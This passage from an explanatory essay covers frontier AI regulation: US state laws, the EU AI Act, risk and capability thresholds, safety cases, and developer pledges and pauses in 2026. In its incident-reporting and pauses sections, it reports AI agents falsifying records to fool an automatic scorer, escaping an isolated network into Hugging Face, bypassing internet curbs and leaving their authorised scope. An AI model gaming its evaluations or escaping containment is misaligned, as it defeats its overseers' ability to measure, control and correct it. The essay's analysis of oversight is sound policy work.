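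But the laws' figure of 50 deaths is low enough that the argument for exceptional care mostly doesn't apply. At $10 million a life, that many deaths would cost $500 million, and the laws' heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above that amount. Such a company could usually pay, so liability should deter harm of this size fairly well, and Steinhardt would have left much of such harm to the courts.

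The state laws' lack of a second, higher threshold matters more. If the tolerable frequency of an accident falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills 800 million people must be 16 million times rarer than one that kills 50. The laws put both in the same class, so a developer may treat them alike.

The definition also leaves out most of Steinhardt's five candidates. It covers only single incidents, which excludes unemployment and the small, accumulating harms that worry Kasirzadeh. The laws exempt lawful activity by the federal government, which would include most American uses of autonomous weapons. Cyber-attacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control, so a criminal gang that closely directed its AI agents could do $20 billion of damage without causing a "catastrophe" in the legal sense. Mis-optimization and biological weapons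 fit the definition best.

The European definition is much wider. The text quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, through either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. Mass unemployment or a slow loss of trust in elections could qualify. Like Steinhardt's test, the definition sets no numerical threshold, so a developer and a regulator can disagree about whether a risk is large enough to count.

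### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

None of the three state laws sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. They refer to a "foreseeable and material" risk, which could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The AI Act defines risk the way safety engineers do, according to the European Commission's *Article 3*, but it doesn't set a maximum either.

Legislators and developers rely on other thresholds instead. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds and give each a different job.

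| Threshold | What it measures | Who sets it today | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used to train the model | Legislators | A first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look |
| Capability | What the model can do | Developers | The main trigger for extra safeguards or a pause |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Hardly anyone | A guide for setting capability thresholds, and one consideration in decisions |

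The three states apply their laws to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. A developer can count operations exactly and predict the number before training starts. But the count is a poor measure of danger, since a model trained mainly on protein data and one trained mainly on novels could need the same number of operations. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous later. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

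Capabilities are a better guide to risk, though still an indirect one. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. They warned that this could make thresholds needlessly strict, or too lax if a developer overlooked how many people would try to misuse the model.

Koessler and colleagues therefore propose working backwards from a risk threshold. An invented example shows the steps:

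1. The developer decides that its model may add at most 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of an engineered epidemic that kills over a million people.
2. It builds a risk model, which assumes that 20 people a year will seriously try to start one, and that 1 in 100 of the pathogens they produce would spread that far.
3. If the AI model raises each person's chance of producing a pathogen by *u*, the added risk is 20 × *u* × 0.01. This stays within the limit if *u* is below 1 in 20,000, so that becomes the first capability threshold.
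4. If filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help, *u* can be as high as 1 in 200. Above that second threshold, the developer needs better filters or must hold the model back.

Measuring risk in deaths lets a developer treat cyber-attacks and epidemics consistently, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow far more risk in one field than in another. A developer that sets its risk limit in advance will also find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. And regulators can set the limit without prescribing particular safeguards, which might soon be out of date.

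The example also shows why Koessler and colleagues would not let a risk threshold alone decide. Nobody knows how many people a year would try, and if the number is 200 rather than 20, both capability thresholds are ten times too high. A developer eager to release its model has a reason to choose 20. Testers would also struggle to measure *u*. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 1 in 200 would take a test of about 600 novices, all of whom failed. That is nearly eight times as many people as used AI in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A general-purpose model also has too many uses for anyone to analyze every route to harm. Finally, somebody has to decide how to weigh deaths against a model's benefits and the cost of safeguards, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately make that decision.

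Crossing a threshold might require a developer to notify its board, bring in outside testers or ask a regulator for permission, instead of triggering an automatic ban. This makes an unreliable estimate less dangerous to use, because a wrong figure leads to more scrutiny and doesn't by itself stop a good product or release a bad one.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing that every developer state its risk tolerance explicitly, preferably as a probability and a severity, and translate it into pairs of indicators, one measuring the danger and the other the safeguard. In the example above, a *u* of up to 1 in 200 would be paired with a filter that stops 99% of attempts. Ziosi and colleagues describe the framework as an adaptation of practice in nuclear power and aviation. Its main advantage is openness, since outsiders could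 dispute the tolerance itself, but its figures would be no more accurate than those in any other risk model.

The European Code comes closer to this than the state laws do. Its signatories must write down and justify criteria for deciding when a systemic risk is acceptable. Under Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must use those criteria to decide whether to go on developing or selling a model. They must also divide each risk into tiers with matching safeguards and estimate when their models will reach the next tier. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet assess fully. But the tiers must be based on capabilities, and developers may add estimates of risk if they choose. Developers set their own criteria, and the EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

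### Counting only the added risk

In the example, the developer's limit applied to marginal risk, which is the risk that its model adds to what would exist without it. If a library book already explains how to make a poison, a chatbot that repeats the page adds almost nothing, and withholding the chatbot would protect nobody. Developers also argue that they should not be responsible for dangers that would exist anyway.

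The effect of a limit on added risk depends on what the developer compares its model with. Suppose that the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic is 1 in 10,000 without advanced AI, and that companies may release any model that raises the current chance by no more than 5%. After 50 releases that each raise it by 5%, the chance would be roughly 1 in 870, about 11.5 times (1.05⁵⁰) the original, even though every company followed the rule. If they had all measured from the original 1 in 10,000, the first model would have used up the whole allowance.

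Two releases at the same time cause a similar problem. Suppose that either of two equally capable models would double the risk, and that having both is no worse than having one. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, because the other is available. Yet the risk has doubled, and it would not have risen if neither developer had released its model.

The state laws exclude harm from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's model provides the same information. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a similar baseline. It tracks a type of harm only if people couldn't cause it with tools other than frontier AI, such as those available in 2021.

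However, OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its own requirements if another company releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed, announce the decision and judge that relaxing the requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning is that a careful company that falls behind in a race between developers may protect nobody. But if several companies adopt this exception, the least careful one can set the standard for the rest, even if each can show that its own change added little risk.

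### What the laws make developers do

The state laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework covers ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, and the dangers of using its models internally. In California it must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and in New York it must describe in detail how the developer "handles" each one. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. Making materially false statements about catastrophic risk is illegal.

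No official has to approve any of this. A developer that publishes its threshold and keeps to it complies fully, however high the threshold is. A nuclear operator, by contrast, needs a licence and has to satisfy an inspector.

Illinois also requires an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the law's most significant difference from the other two. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework. This should expose broken promises, but the auditor doesn't have to judge whether those promises were strict enough.

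The state fines are small for a large company. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. New York and Illinois can fine a developer $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue earns $3 million in a little over two days. The AI Act allows fines that would matter to a large company, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

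Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. If people are in imminent danger, all three require a report within 24 hours. The term covers only deaths or injuries after a model escapes control or is stolen, harm large enough to meet the legal definition of a catastrophe, and some cases of deception. A model's deception counts if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, and this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

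The July breach of Hugging Face shows how much this may leave out. Nobody has reported a death, or damage close to $1 billion. Some agents falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, but this happened during an evaluation, and what that evaluation was designed to provoke is open to legal dispute. Californian law may therefore not have required OpenAI to report one of the most informative AI accidents so far. The European Code does at least name near misses as a possible reason for a developer to review its framework.

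California's legislators wrote that they wanted more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. They noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough. They also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. Requiring transparency is a reasonable first step for a government that doesn't yet know which safeguards work, because it can collect evidence before it writes detailed rules. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, compared it with the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported.

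The bill passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Anthropic's representative said that enforceable accountability matters more as models become more powerful, the Daily Herald reported. The two companies may also have supported the law because it requires little beyond what they already do. It is still useful because it binds competitors who do less.

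Critics think lobbying weakened the rules. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes Governor Hochul's proposed changes to New York's RAISE Act as a complete rewrite, although legislators won back some of what she had removed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final Act does not require audits or protect whistleblowers, and sets lower fines than the original bill. Hochul said she was acting because the federal government would not protect people from AI. The Act's wording matches California's, so developers don't have to follow two sets of definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the shared template in effect a national standard.

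An early draft of California's bill also required audits, but only from 2030, to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Requiring audits sooner would not by itself supply people who know how to audit a frontier model.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

The laws leave so much to developers' own frameworks that the quality of those frameworks matters. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

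A company could close the gap between 35% and 52% by copying its rivals, which is encouraging. The remaining gap is harder to close because it consists of things that no company does. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical risk tolerance, capability thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic search for unknown risks. These measures are close to what the argument for extra precaution requires.

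The scores need careful interpretation, however. Campos and Papadatos worked on both the ratings and the 2025 proposal for explicit risk tolerances, so companies lost marks partly for not doing what the raters had recommended. A developer could reply that risk estimates are still too unreliable for a numerical limit to mean much, as Koessler and colleagues argue. The raters also judged companies' documents rather than their conduct, which may be better or worse. For example, OpenAI had a detailed framework in July 2026 but left its usual safeguards out of the evaluation that went wrong.

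The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, assesses AI companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a charity, called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so it is hardly neutral, but independent experts assign the grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and five other companies received grades around D. No company received more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The reviewers based the grades on the precautions they thought the danger demands, so a critic who considers the danger small would give higher grades. The ranking is more informative than the grades because it shows that some companies take precautions that others could also take but don't.

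### Safety cases

Industries with a risk of major accidents often require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Before then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. Afterward, operators had to explain how a platform could fail and why their precautions were adequate, and inspectors could reject the explanation.

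Requiring a safety case would reverse the present burden of proof for AI, because a developer would have to show that its precautions are enough, rather than only describe them as the state laws require. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument a developer could use: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Inability is the easiest to show, but it stops being true as models improve. The developer must then rely on its controls, which can fail, as the breach of Hugging Face shows.

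OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to make a safety case before starting a large training run. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports the company's wider call for binding regulation that month. The timing of the safety case matters because California requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

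A safety case for a training run can't include tests of the finished model, because there isn't one yet. It would have to rest on claims such as these:

- smaller models trained the same way stayed within certain limits, and the new one should not exceed them by much;
- staff will test the model at fixed points and stop the run if it passes a stated capability;
- the model can't reach any computer outside its own network, whatever it tries;
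- if it does get out, monitoring will alert somebody who can switch it off within minutes.

A good reviewer tries to refute each claim. Before the July evaluation, such a reviewer might have asked how agents on an isolated network installed software, and found the shared service through which they later escaped. The method is useful here even without a probability, because the developer has to write down assumptions that others can check.

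A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. An AI developer that has already spent a billion dollars preparing a training run would face similar pressure to conclude that the run is safe. The value of a safety case therefore depends largely on whether the reviewer is independent and can refuse permission.

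### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Developers' own promises, which they can change, have been the main protection so far. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped that pledge from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

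A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone can increase the total risk. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards. But the old pledge was valuable because it applied even when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. A promise to pause only with a comfortable lead will probably not bind the company in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Outsiders also cannot check how large a lead the company thinks it has.

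OpenAI kept its thresholds. Its framework rates capabilities as "High" if they significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and as "Critical", the highest level, if they open unprecedented ones. In cyber-security, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires them during development too. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-6 Astra, the first Critical rating for cyber-attack, and it began releasing the model two days later.

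The framework permits that sequence, though a nuclear regulator might find it alarming. Crossing the threshold calls for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The threshold therefore had an effect, but OpenAI set it, tested the model, designed the safeguards and decided they were sufficient, and no outside body had the power to overrule the company.

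Developers also paused some of their work during the year. After the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused far more of its work, including other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked this later pause to another escape attempt. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

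These pauses suggest that companies can delay despite competition, but they also show the limits of voluntary action. Most followed an accident, the company decided how long they lasted, and nobody outside had agreed in advance what would justify starting again. OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra was an exception, because the company acted on a test before the public could use the model, as a capability framework is supposed to ensure. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

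### The call to slow down and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on the industry to slow down. He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

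The order of the steps makes sense. Developers that would be careful if their rivals were careful too mainly need a way to check on one another, which resident evaluators could provide. Developers that would race anyway need to face a penalty, which two companies can't impose on the others. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. He holds that each company can judge its own products, which works well for harms to the company and its customers but badly for harms to everyone else.

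The American government preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He had promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

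A government that believes AI's benefits are large, and that rivals will not wait, has a reason to prefer voluntary promises to binding rules. Promises are also quicker to make. Six companies agreed to outside auditors more than a year before Illinois requires them. But the accord sets no limit on risk and no penalty, so a company that broke its promise would lose little except its reputation. The accord is also unlikely to replace the state laws. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal standard instead of its own only if the federal one requires equally strict audits and incident reports, and a developer that chose this option and failed to meet the federal standard would be breaking Illinois law.
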